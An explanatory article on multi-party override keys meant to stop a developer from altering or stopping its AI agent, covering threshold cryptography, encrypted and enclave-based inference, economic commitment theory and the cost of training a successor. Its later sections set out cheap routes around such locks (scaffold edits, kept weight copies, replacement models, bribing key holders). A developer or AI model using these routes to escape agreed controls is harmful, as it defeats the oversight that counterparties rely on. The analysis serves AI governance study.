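# Can a developer get around multi-party override keys by retraining or replacing its AI agent?

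## What is a multi-party override key, and what does it lock?

A multi-party override key is a cryptographic key that several parties hold jointly. The developer of an AI agent cannot change, redirect or stop the agent without it. An agent is a program built around a large language model that reads documents and messages, makes decisions and acts on them with little supervision. Ordinarily, its developer can do whatever it likes with it. A developer that adopts an override key has promised somebody to leave the agent alone on stated terms, and has made it impossible to break that promise without help from people outside the company. An override is an act that breaks those terms. The key holders are the parties with a share of the key, and the counterparty is whoever relies on the promise.

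In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent arbitrates between two shipping firms. When a container arrives late or water-damaged, both firms submit their documents and the agent decides who pays. Both have agreed in advance to accept the ruling. Neither firm would agree to this if the other could later pressure the developer to bias the agent. So the developer promises not to alter the agent for two years without the consent of three out of five key holders: the developer itself, each of the two firms, a bank, and a maritime arbitration institute. The developer and one cooperative firm would hold only two keys, so they would still have to persuade the bank, the institute or the other firm.

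### What there is to lock

The core of such an agent is its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns input into output. The developer handles these weights as a file. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, which changes the numbers slightly and produces a different file. Any different set of weights that takes over the agent's job is a successor, whether the developer fine-tuned it, trained it from scratch or bought it.

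The scaffold surrounds the weights and consists of instructions, memory, tools, filters, and the routing that decides which model answers which request. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a commercial language-model service into five layers: the model and its customizations, the software that runs the model, the interface that checks and bills requests, the application that assembles the text the model will read, and whatever happens to the output afterwards. A lock on the weights affects only one of these layers, so an agent described as "locked" may still be open to changes in the other four.

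### Why a developer would want its hands tied

A developer can benefit commercially from giving up control over its agent. A shipping firm that uses the agent as an arbitrator needs to know how it will behave next spring, and it can't know that if the developer can rewrite the agent overnight to suit itself. A developer that cannot override its agent can sell the firm an assurance that it won't make such changes.

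Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several that depend on social infrastructure: a reputation one could lose, a trusted third party who is given the decision, a contract, or hardware. An override key borrows from the last three. Its terms read like a contract, outsiders take over part of the decision, and hardware is meant to make the contract hard to breach, whereas a court could only award damages after a breach.

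"Override" has to include stopping the agent as well as changing it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a commitment built into an agent's weights does little if the user can simply shut the agent down. A developer could likewise break its promise without changing any weights, by switching the arbitrator off a week before an unwelcome ruling.

The shipping firms also cannot impose any of this themselves, so the developer has to volunteer. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 published defences for language-model services and found that customers could not unilaterally adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider.

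### Running, updating, commanding

People who propose an override key may have quite different locks in mind, and these locks fail in different ways.

The key can gate *decrypting and running the weights*. The developer keeps the weights only in encrypted form, and the holders share the decryption key. Without three of them, nobody can load the model or fine-tune it, since ordinary training needs unencrypted weights. Running the agent therefore needs the same permission as altering it, which is awkward because the shipping firms want the agent to rule every day without asking anyone. If the server crashes, three holders have to take part before it can restart, so any three who stay away can keep the agent offline.

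The key can instead control the installation of changed weights, much like signed updates on a phone. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a secret key can compute for a given file, but that anyone can check. The server stores a digest of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It loads a file only if the file matches the digest or comes with three valid signatures. The developer can therefore run the approved weights without consent but needs consent to change them, which is what the shipping promise calls for. But the check is itself software on a machine the developer owns, so a developer that can delete it does not need the signatures.

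Finally, the key can restrict *issuing an override command*, such as an order to pause, to reopen a case or to shut down. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) includes a small working example in which three people hold signing keys and an order counts only if enough of them have signed it. The researchers generated 1,000 orders for each of seven situations. Orders went through only when they had enough valid signatures, and the software caught an attempt to count one person twice. This is decent evidence that the software counts signatures correctly, though that isn't the hard part of the problem. The experiment doesn't cover a developer that reaches the agent through a path that requires no signatures.

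### How to split a key so that two shares work and one is useless

All three locks use a threshold scheme, which splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it but fewer than k cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic scheme in 1979. It relies on the fact from school geometry that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme (the "dealer") picks a slope at random, say 5, and writes down the line

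f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17)

where "modulo 17" means that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder gets a point somewhere else on it:

- f(1) = 12, so the first holder's share is (1, 12).
- f(2) = 17, which leaves remainder 0, so the second holder's share is (2, 0).
- f(3) = 22, which leaves remainder 5, so the third holder's share is (3, 5).

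The holders of (1, 12) and (2, 0) can recover the secret together. The slope between their points is (0 − 12)/(2 − 1) = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 12 − 5 = 7, the secret. The holders of (1, 12) and (3, 5) can recover it the same way. Their slope is −7/2, and since −7 equals 10 modulo 17, this is 10/2 = 5 again.

Alone, the holder of (1, 12) can work out only that the secret plus the slope equals 12, modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on up to a secret of 16 with a slope of 13. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer drew the slope at random from all 17 values, so the share leaves every secret just as likely as it was before. (The dealer has to allow a slope of 0, or the holder could rule out 12 as the secret.) A faster computer does not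 help, because every guess fits the share equally well.

Larger thresholds require polynomials of higher degree. The shipping case needs three out of five, so the dealer draws a random parabola f(x) = s + ax + bx², with the secret s at x = 0, and hands out five points on it. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore s, while two are compatible with every value of s. A real key would be a number of perhaps 256 bits, and the modulus a prime larger than the key, but the procedure is the same. The parties split only this short key, and the large weights file stays in one piece, encrypted under it.

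The basic scheme exposes the whole key at two points. The dealer knows the key when splitting it, so if the developer is the dealer, it can secretly keep a copy, and the rest of the procedure gives no real protection. When three holders combine their shares, the computer that combines them has the whole key from then on.

Both problems have known remedies. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition of threshold decryption: each holder applies its own share to the encrypted data, and combining enough of these partial results yields the plain data. The holders never assemble the key. They can also generate it jointly, so they don't have to trust a dealer. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates both steps among three sites fitting a medical survival model. All three sites had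 to contribute to each decryption, and the fitted coefficients matched those of an unencrypted calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. Losing a single share under that scheme would lock everyone out, which is a good reason to require three shares out of five for a promise that has to last two years.

### Sharing control of the model itself

Splitting a key is easy and well understood, but protecting the weights after the holders have used it is harder. If the weights then sit unencrypted in the memory of the developer's server, the developer can copy them and use the copy without the key.

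Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) considered a stronger form of control in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They asked whether several parties could train a model together so that every pass through it, in training and in use, would require each party's consent. They compared two existing techniques with one of their own, and enclaves have since become another option.

*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The weights and the result stay encrypted, and the parties who share the key decide whether anyone can read the result. Under *secure multi-party computation*, each number is split into shares, much as in the example above. The parties compute on their own shares, exchange messages as they do so, and combine their final shares to get the answer. Either technique would give the shipping firms a real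 veto. In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead of each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multi-party computation, and concluded that both were infeasible for training large networks.

Eight years on, researchers can push a real language model through either technique, which in 2018 would have sounded fanciful. It remains painfully slow. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 20 homomorphic systems, running models of up to eight billion weights, and found them roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use. That looks worse than the figure from 2018, but the two measure different things: one counts single multiplications, the other a whole language model, including steps that are trivial in the clear and expensive under encryption.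 (In between, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gave a slowdown of 100 times for encrypted deep learning, so the number depends a great deal on what one chooses to encrypt.)

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing an encrypted input of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. That input is about a hundred words, which is shorter than a bill of lading would be. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a similar job on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

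For multi-party computation the best overview is by Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, who audited 62 systems of both kinds. The largest model that anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They also projected what it would cost to produce one token with a model of 70 billion weights:

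| Technique (system) | Models of 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion weights, projected | Proviso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties plus a dealer of prepared key material (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes | leaves out preparing and moving about 1.4 terabytes of that material |
| Secret sharing among three parties (PUMA) | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes | fast local network |
| Homomorphic encryption mixed with two-party computation (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours | ordinary processors |
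| Homomorphic encryption alone (NEXUS) | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours | one query at a time; about 7.6 minutes per token at 70 billion weights if 32 queries share the work |

An unprotected model of that size takes tens of milliseconds per token. The systems in the table make different assumptions, so the table is not a ranking. Das and colleagues found only one pair out of 1,891 whose published results were directly comparable.

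A more basic reason for caution about override keys is that nearly all of this work aims to protect a customer's data from the provider. Fan and colleagues state that their server holds the weights unencrypted and that they don't try to protect them. Even "model privacy", as Das and colleagues define it, means hiding the provider's weights from the customer, while the provider keeps its own copy. A shared lock on an agent would instead have to hide the weights from the developer. Encrypting the weights as well would make most of the model's multiplications involve two encrypted numbers instead of one, so the homomorphic timings above are probably a lower bound. Also, 55 of the 62 systems are designed for parties that follow the protocol and at most try to learn private information, which may not be true of a developer looking for a way out of its promise.

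Martic and colleagues proposed *splitting the parameters* between parties instead of encrypting them, which doesn't slow the model down much. Alice holds the first layer of the network and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob sends corrections back. Neither can run the complete model alone, but this protects the model only to the extent that the missing part is hard to retrain. Martic and colleagues measured this and found that retraining the missing part can take considerably less compute than training the whole model.

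Splitting the weights also works poorly with thresholds. Suppose any three of the five holders in the shipping case should be able to run the model, but no two should. One way is to cut the weights into ten equal blocks, one for each possible pair of holders, and give each block to the three holders outside that pair. Any three holders then have all ten blocks between them, and any two lack exactly one. Two colluding holders would therefore already have 90 per cent of the model, whereas under Shamir's scheme they would learn nothing from their two shares.

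That leaves *enclaves*, or trusted execution environments, which are areas of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that current Intel and Nvidia hardware is meant to encrypt the enclave's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and to detect tampering with that memory. It is also meant to provide remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded at launch. An outsider can then trace that signature back to the chip's manufacturer before trusting the machine.

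In the shipping case, this would work roughly as follows. The five holders agree on a short program, read its source code and note its digest. The developer starts the program in an enclave on its own server. Each holder checks the signed statement against the digest and, if they match, sends its share of the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Once three shares arrive, the program assembles the key, decrypts the weights and begins hearing cases. From then on, it accepts different weights or an order to stop only with three signatures. Although the developer owns the server, it cannot read the key or access the weights, provided the hardware works as its makers claim.

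*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical in 2024, but speed is no longer an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent in well-configured use and 10 to 13 per cent in training on eight chips, though badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, but an outside study at ETH Zurich, Chrapek and Copik's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the slowdown, so using an enclave still means trusting the chip manufacturer. The cryptographic techniques rely on mathematics instead, but they run thousands of times slower. For an arbitrator that has to read long files and answer the same day, an enclave is the only one of the four options that combines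 a usable speed with a proper threshold.

### A lock on a file

Even if the enclave runs exactly the weights that the parties approved, the attestation is valid, and the right parties hold the five shares, the developer can still train a second model on other machines and point the arbitration service's address at it. The developer needs no signatures for this, because the locked agent stays unaltered in its enclave and only stops receiving cases.

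A developer can do this without acting in bad faith. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), one of the ordinary selection pressures on AI systems is that developers and users discard and replace them based on how well they perform. Two years is a long time to keep a model in service, and the developer may believe the new one is a better arbitrator.

A digest cannot show whether the promise has survived. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that when agents rewrite their own code, a digest can identify an agent's files but not which running copy has the authority to act. Someone can install the same files twice, or restore them after a revocation. A technician can also rebuild the software without changing what it does, and the digest will differ even though everyone would call it the same agent.

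The objection to override keys is that they lock only a file, and the developer can break its promise without changing that file. The two shipping firms want whoever rules on their disputes next spring to rule as the agent did when they signed. They care about this rather than whether the numbers in the file stay the same for two years.

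## Can a promise bind if its maker can replace the agent that carries it?

Economists have studied this question for human agents since the 1950s. They call anyone who acts for someone else an agent, and they call whoever the agent acts for the principal. A principal whose promises are not readily believed can sometimes do better by sending an agent with fixed instructions, because nobody can persuade the agent to depart from them. The developer of the shipping arbitrator is trying the same thing. Whether this works when the developer can also replace the agent depends on how much the developer would lose by doing so, and economists disagree about where such a loss could come from.

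### Schelling's house buyer

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer gains nothing by saying that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. This makes $16,000 his real limit, and a seller who understands the bet can either accept that price or keep the house.

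Using an agent can make a commitment binding, as the bet does. Schelling requires that the agent's instructions be difficult or impossible to change and that the other side can see this. In his example, a board of directors authorises a buyer to pay no more than $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. The delay matters as much as the price limit, because if the board could meet tomorrow and send another buyer with a larger budget, the seller would simply wait. An override key holds an AI agent to its instructions, as the buyer is held to his, but it does not stop the developer from retraining or replacing the agent.

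Schelling also noticed that the seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he may as well take the money. The price of buying out whoever guards a promise therefore depends on what the guard stands to lose, which can be far less than the promise is worth.

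Schelling suggested that placing bets with many people would help, because it might cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. In a footnote he also imagined institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. The shipping arrangement draws on both ideas, since it has five key holders instead of one, and one of them is an arbitration institute that would lose most of its business if it became known for taking bribes. (Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a formal model on the same idea, in which a bargainer can commit only because conceding carries a penalty.) Splitting the key among several parties is therefore sound protection against bribery.

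### Contracts that nobody can see, or that anyone can rewrite

Schelling's buyer makes sure the seller knows about the bet. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between a principal and an agent can commit them when outsiders cannot observe it. He compared Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. He found that the contract cannot commit them if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail. A clause the parties wrote to motivate the agent or share risk with him may then, as a side effect, commit the agent credibly.

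A small game in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) separates the conditions under which a promise binds. A proposer has three dollars to divide and can offer the responder either one or two. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Without a contract, the responder accepts one dollar because it is better than nothing, so the proposer offers one. The responder would like to commit to refusing a low offer, so he signs a contract with an outsider that charges him more than an extra dollar if he accepts such an offer.

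If the proposer can see this contract and nobody can change it, she offers two dollars. If she cannot see it, the game has two equilibria, one in which she offers two dollars and one in which she offers one. If the responder and the outsider can rewrite the contract after the offer arrives, and both know the offer, she offers one dollar whether or not she saw the original. She can work out in advance that they will rewrite it after a low offer, because honouring it would lose them a dollar they could share.

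So visibility helps only if the parties cannot renegotiate freely. Renegotiation also limits a more hopeful result from Koçkesen (2007). In *Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments*, he found that when players move in turn, hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which both players get more than they could guarantee themselves. Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that this holds for contracts the parties cannot renegotiate. Also, "can support" means only that the favourable outcome is one equilibrium among several.

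Commitment can survive renegotiation if something hinders the renegotiation. Suppose the outsider never learns which offer the proposer made. The responder asks to be released from his commitment because the offer was only one dollar, but he would say the same if it had been two. So the outsider refuses to change the terms, and the proposer, expecting this, may offer two dollars after all.

This friction is unreliable. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen 2008), an earlier version of the work, follows the bargaining game with one in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. The second mover sends an agent, and wants him to go to her favourite place whatever the first player does. Her contract charges him 2 for going there and 3 for going to the other place. The first player goes to the other place anyway. Under the contract, the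 agent would end up alone and 2 out of pocket. He instead proposes a flat charge of 2.5 and joins the first player, which earns him 1 and leaves him only 1.5 out of pocket. The principal accepts because she gets 2.5 instead of 2 whatever the first player did, so her ignorance of that move no longer protects the contract as it did in the bargaining game. A bank that holds a share of an override key might likewise see through a false story about a faulty agent and still accept a large enough payment.

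*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that principals announce publicly but can rewrite in secret, both before and after each of the two agents learns private information about himself. The public announcements can still have some force, depending on how one agent's action changes the other's best response and on whether a rival's action directly helps or harms the principal. The possibility of renegotiation is crucial to this effect in the model, so secret renegotiation doesn't always destroy commitment. Whether it does depends on the details of the game, which is a problem for two shipping firms that have only a public announcement to go on.

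*Commitments with Third Parties* (Green, 1992) reaches a harsher conclusion, that an agent under a visible, irrevocable contract helps the principal only if she can cut off further communication, either with the agent or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they will bargain again after the contract is signed, and the principal never does better than she would have done alone. The only contracts that might help her are those that sometimes leave her or the agent worse off with a larger share of the bargain, and the opponent can exploit these by offering the agent an additional contract. She may then end up with less than if she had never hired an agent.

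An enclave fits Green's condition fairly well, since the developer cannot give the agent new orders without three signatures. Remote attestation provides the visibility Schelling asked for, at least for the weights. But these results concern principals who change an agent's terms or bargain around them. They don't cover a developer that leaves the terms alone and replaces the agent, as a government might replace the head of its central bank.

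### Replacing the central banker

A government wants low inflation and promises it. Firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year. Once wages are fixed, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Wage setters know this and allow for inflation from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. One remedy is to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, or who faces a penalty for causing it.

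The government can still overrule or dismiss this banker. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. According to Debelle and Fischer's summary in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, the banker then responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones. A large disturbance could make overruling worth the penalty, so the banker moves towards what the government wants before it steps in. A moderate penalty can therefore produce a promise that holds in ordinary years but is relaxed in a crisis, which may be what everybody wants.

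McCallum (1995) objected to the whole approach in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He argued that if a government has no way to bind itself, the government and its central bank together have the same problem, and a contract between them only relocates the motive for breaking the promise. The shipping firms could likewise object that if they cannot trust the developer to leave the rulings alone, they have no reason to trust it to keep sending cases to the locked agent.

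The usual reply was that the cost of replacing a central banker protects him. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen, 1997) tested that reply and found that the cost improves outcomes but makes the best policy harder to sustain.

### Jensen's model, step by step

Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (the title of Jensen's paper begins the same way), restates the model equation by equation. The version below uses simpler notation.

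1. The government appoints a banker and announces a penalty rate *a* for inflation.
2. Wage setters form their expectations.
3. The government sets the actual penalty rate *f*. If *f* differs from *a*, it bears a cost of *r*(*f* − *a*)², where *r* measures how much it minds. Jensen calls this a reappointment cost.
4. The banker sets inflation, taking the actual penalty into account.

Let *b* be the rate of inflation if the government ran monetary policy itself. Let *m* be a number above 1, which is larger the more the government cares about output and the more strongly output responds to surprise inflation. At step 3 wages are already fixed, and the government's best choice is

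f = a × rm / (1 + rm)

The fraction is below 1 unless *r* is infinite, so the government imposes a smaller penalty than it announced. Its loss from breaking the promise grows with the square of the cut, so with a small enough cut it loses less than it gains from the additional output.

Wage setters foresee the cut and expect inflation of *b* − *f*. The government foresees their reaction too, and picks the announcement that suits it best. Inflation ends up at

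b / (1 + rm²)

With invented values of *b* = 6 per cent, *m* = 1.5 and *r* = 4, the government announces a penalty rate of 6.3 and imposes six-sevenths of it, or 5.4. Inflation is then 6 − 5.4 = 0.6 per cent, which is far below 6 per cent but not zero. Raising *r* to 20 still leaves inflation of about 0.13 per cent.

The government could try to do better by building up trust over many years, but the banker makes this harder. Suppose wage setters expect zero inflation as long as the government delivers it, and after any breach they expect the no-trust outcome for one year. Without a banker, cheating brings a gain of 24 now and a loss of 36 next year, in the units of the government's loss function. The government keeps its word if it values a loss next year at two-thirds or more of the same loss today. With the banker and *r* = 4, cheating gains only about 3.4, but next year's loss falls to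 3.6, so the government must value that loss at 95 per cent or more of the same loss today. In general, the banker raises the threshold from 1/*m* to (1 + *rm*²) / (*m*(1 + *rm*)).

With delegation, a government that loses its reputation faces inflation of only 0.6 per cent instead of 6 per cent, so it has less reason to protect that reputation. Jensen concluded that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged, and then only if reappointment costs nothing. Bilbiie (2006) agreed, showing in *Deus ex machina* that the best form of delegation itself requires commitment in two standard models.

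Both halves of Jensen's result apply to AI agents, though the first applies only to the scaffold. It depends on small breaches carrying almost no penalty. The developer can reword a scaffold instruction slightly, see whether anyone complains, and then reword it a little more. The weights lock doesn't allow this, because changing one bit takes as many signatures as changing all of them. The second half should worry anyone who relies on the developer's reputation to cover what the keys don't. If customers would go on trusting the developer after a scandal because the keys are still in place, the keys have reduced what the developer stands to lose by cheating.

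### What could make replacement expensive?

Rotondi's own answer to Jensen relies on the banker's reputation. Suppose the banker announces a target of zero inflation and has enough of a reputation at stake to keep to it even if the government cuts the penalty. A government that cuts the penalty then pays the reappointment cost and gets no surprise inflation in return, so it has no reason to try. The cost therefore no longer has to be infinite, and under Rotondi's assumptions a value of *r* below 0.5 is enough. In the discussion paper *Delegation of Monetary Policy: More than a Relocation of the Time-Inconsistency Problem*, Driffill and Rotondi find that delegation with reappointment costs also lets some economies sustain zero inflation where people discount the future too heavily to manage it otherwise.

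This is a good reply to Jensen, but it doesn't apply to the override key. The reply works because the same banker still sets inflation after the government has turned against him, whereas a locked arbitrator may stop receiving cases.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) argue in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that political institutions outside the contract can slow renegotiation, reduce what anyone gains from it, or rule it out. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. According to a brief description in Perino's *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008), Moser (1999) and Keefer and Stasavage (2003) found that delegation improves commitment when several parties with differing interests can each veto a change. Those parties seem much like a group of key holders, but a legislature's veto can cover the dismissal of the banker and the choice of his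 successor, while the key holders can only block changes to a file.

The evidence from central banks fits this emphasis on surroundings, but it is weak. Debelle and Fischer report that industrialised countries whose central banks have more legal independence have had lower inflation. The relationship disappears when the sample includes developing countries, where the estimate has the opposite sign but isn't statistically significant. Legal provisions aren't always followed in practice. Even the result for industrialised countries may only mean that countries that hate inflation also tend to protect their central banks.

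Perino accepts McCallum's premise and builds a model on it. In the model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, but once the project is finished, the government would rather keep the money. It can spend *c* to write the promise into law, and would have to spend *c* again to undo the law. The promise is therefore credible only if making the payment costs the government no more than *c*. Perino then lets the government hand the payment decision to an official who is not tempted to keep the money, and protect the official's decision in exactly the same way and at the same cost.

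If everyone knows from the outset how valuable the project will be, the official adds nothing and McCallum is right. If the value is uncertain, a fixed payment will sometimes be far too high for what the public gets. An official who can respond to the facts, even imperfectly, pays less in those cases. This makes credibility more worthwhile, so the government has a reason to choose a higher *c*, though delegation does not make any given *c* more binding.

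An arbitrator is a good example of this. Nobody can write down two years of rulings in advance, and a fixed tariff for late containers would often be unjust, so an agent that reads each file is worth protecting. Perino's argument gives the developer a good reason to spend more on locks. It also assumes that breaking the promise costs *c* however it is done, which is reasonable for his government but doubtful for the developer. His government has to go through the legislature, while a developer can break the promise in several ways with very different costs.

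### The cheapest way out

The comparison that Perino makes once has to be made for every route by which the developer could break its promise. The rule that follows is a home-made simplification, and none of these economists states it in this form. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking the promise and *L* what it loses if someone catches it. Each route has its own cost *c* and its own chance of detection *p*. The developer's expected profit on a route is *G* − *c* − *pL*. It keeps its word only if that figure is negative for every route, or in other words if

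G < the smallest value of c + pL over all routes

The rule assumes that the developer cares only about money, that each route is sure to work, that the developer keeps *G* even if someone catches it later, and that *L* is the same on every route. None of these assumptions is quite true. Jensen's model, for example, gives reason to think that *L* may fall as the lock gets stronger. But the rule is good enough to show where a promise would fail first.

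Suppose that one of the two shipping firms secretly offers the developer $50 million to tilt the rulings over two years. If the scheme comes to light, the developer loses $100 million in damages and lost business. It can try to get three signatures for a change to the weights. It can train a successor and send the cases there, or run a copy of the weights that it kept from before the lock, altered to favour the firm. Or it can leave the weights alone and change the scaffold. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

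| Route | Cost c | Chance of detection p | c + pL | Expected profit with G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting three key holders | 60 | 0.5 | 110 | −60 |
| Successor | 20 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| Kept copy | 1 | 0.2 | 21 | 29 |
| Scaffold change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 39.9 |

The developer and the firm paying it already hold two of the shares, so the $60 million is the price of a third one. The keys give the developer a strong reason not to take this route, since its expected cost would be $110 million for a gain of $50 million. The firms could rely on the promise if the developer had no other way to break it.

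The promise still fails, because a scaffold change has an expected cost of only 10.1. Better keys would not help, because if corrupting the holders cost ten times as much, the first row would rise to 650 but the smallest value in the table would still be 10.1. Schelling's bet has the same weakness. Paying the forfeit would cost $5,000, more than anyone could gain by it, but a modest payment to the third party would release the buyer.

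With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty *L* would have to exceed $499 million to deter the scaffold change on its own. If the developer could no longer change the scaffold, it would use the kept copy, at a cost of $21 million. Without that copy, it would train a successor at a total cost of $40 million, still less than the $50 million it stands to gain. Half of that $40 million is the assumed cost of training the successor, so a developer with a much higher or lower training cost would face a different decision.

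## What does it cost to train a successor?

The $20 million cost of the successor in that table was made up. The real cost depends on what the developer already has when it decides to break its promise, and on how good the replacement has to be.

The most expensive way to train a successor is from scratch, which takes data, chips and skilled staff. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

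A developer can skip most of this by fine-tuning an existing model for arbitration, either an older one of its own or an open model, whose weights another firm has published. The locked arbitrator was probably also made by fine-tuning an existing model, in which case the developer would only be repeating that step.

In distillation, the developer trains a new model to imitate the locked agent's outputs. This requires case files with the agent's rulings on them and a model to train. The developer can avoid training altogether if another firm sells a model that reads shipping documents well enough. It can then send the cases to that model with suitable instructions, though the supplier might work out what the developer is doing.

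The successor only has to be good enough for the role. An arbitrator of container disputes has to read bills of lading and apply a contract, and nobody would mind if it were worse than the locked agent at proving theorems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that smaller models can outperform larger ones after targeted training. A corrupt developer does need a fairly good model, because the successor has to rule properly in nearly all cases and tilt only a few. (Whether the firms would notice the swap is a separate question.)

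### The model completion problem

Martic and colleagues first measured this kind of cost. They proposed splitting a model's layers between two parties, Alice and Bob, and the proposal depends on how much training Bob would need to replace Alice's layers if he left with his own. They called this the model completion problem, which asks how much training it takes to recover a model's original performance given all the training data and part of the trained weights. They deliberately assumed a strong opponent, who has everything except the missing weights.

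They measured the answer as a fraction of the original training cost:

hardness(α) = the lowest average, over all available retraining procedures, of (steps to reach level α in retraining) ÷ (steps to reach level α in the original training)

At a hardness of 1, the remaining weights are no help to Bob and he might as well start again, while at a hardness near 0 he barely needs Alice. The level α is how far the model has come, as a fraction, from its untrained state to its best result. Suppose an untrained network mislabels every photograph and the fully trained one mislabels 40 per cent. At α = 0.8, the error is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 per cent. If the original training reached that error in 10,000 steps and some retraining procedure reaches it in 1,000, the hardness at that level is at most 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1.

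Hardness is always measured against the cost of reaching the same level, which is less than the cost of the whole training run. It can therefore even be lower at α = 0.8 than at α = 0.5.

Martic and colleagues tried this on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. For supervised learning, they used AlexNet and ResNet50, networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. For reinforcement learning, they used A3C and Rainbow, which play Atari video games, and IMPALA, which they trained on a set of tasks in a simulated environment called DeepMind Lab. In each experiment, the researchers trained the model, overwrote one layer or block with random numbers, and counted the steps it took to recover.

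The experiments mainly compared retraining the whole network with retraining only the missing part. The table gives the median result for whichever was faster, and the ranges show how much the result depended on which part was missing.

| Model and task | Cost of regaining full performance | Cost of regaining the 80 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photographs | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50, photographs | 34–36% | 1–8% |
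| A3C, Atari | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, Atari, stored experience deleted | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, Atari, stored experience kept | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| IMPALA, DeepMind Lab | 39–51% | no figure (33–55% at the 90 per cent level) |

Reaching full performance took about 40 per cent of the original training in many of these settings. For the photograph classifiers, reaching slightly lower performance took far less training. A developer whose successor only has to be good enough can accept slightly lower performance.

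The size of the missing part hardly affected how much training it took to replace it. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which has 0.6 per cent of the weights, took 66 per cent of the original training, while replacing a layer with 93 per cent of the weights took 33 per cent. So a bank or an institute that holds a large piece of a split model may have a weaker veto than one that holds a small piece, and nobody can tell whether it does without running the experiment.

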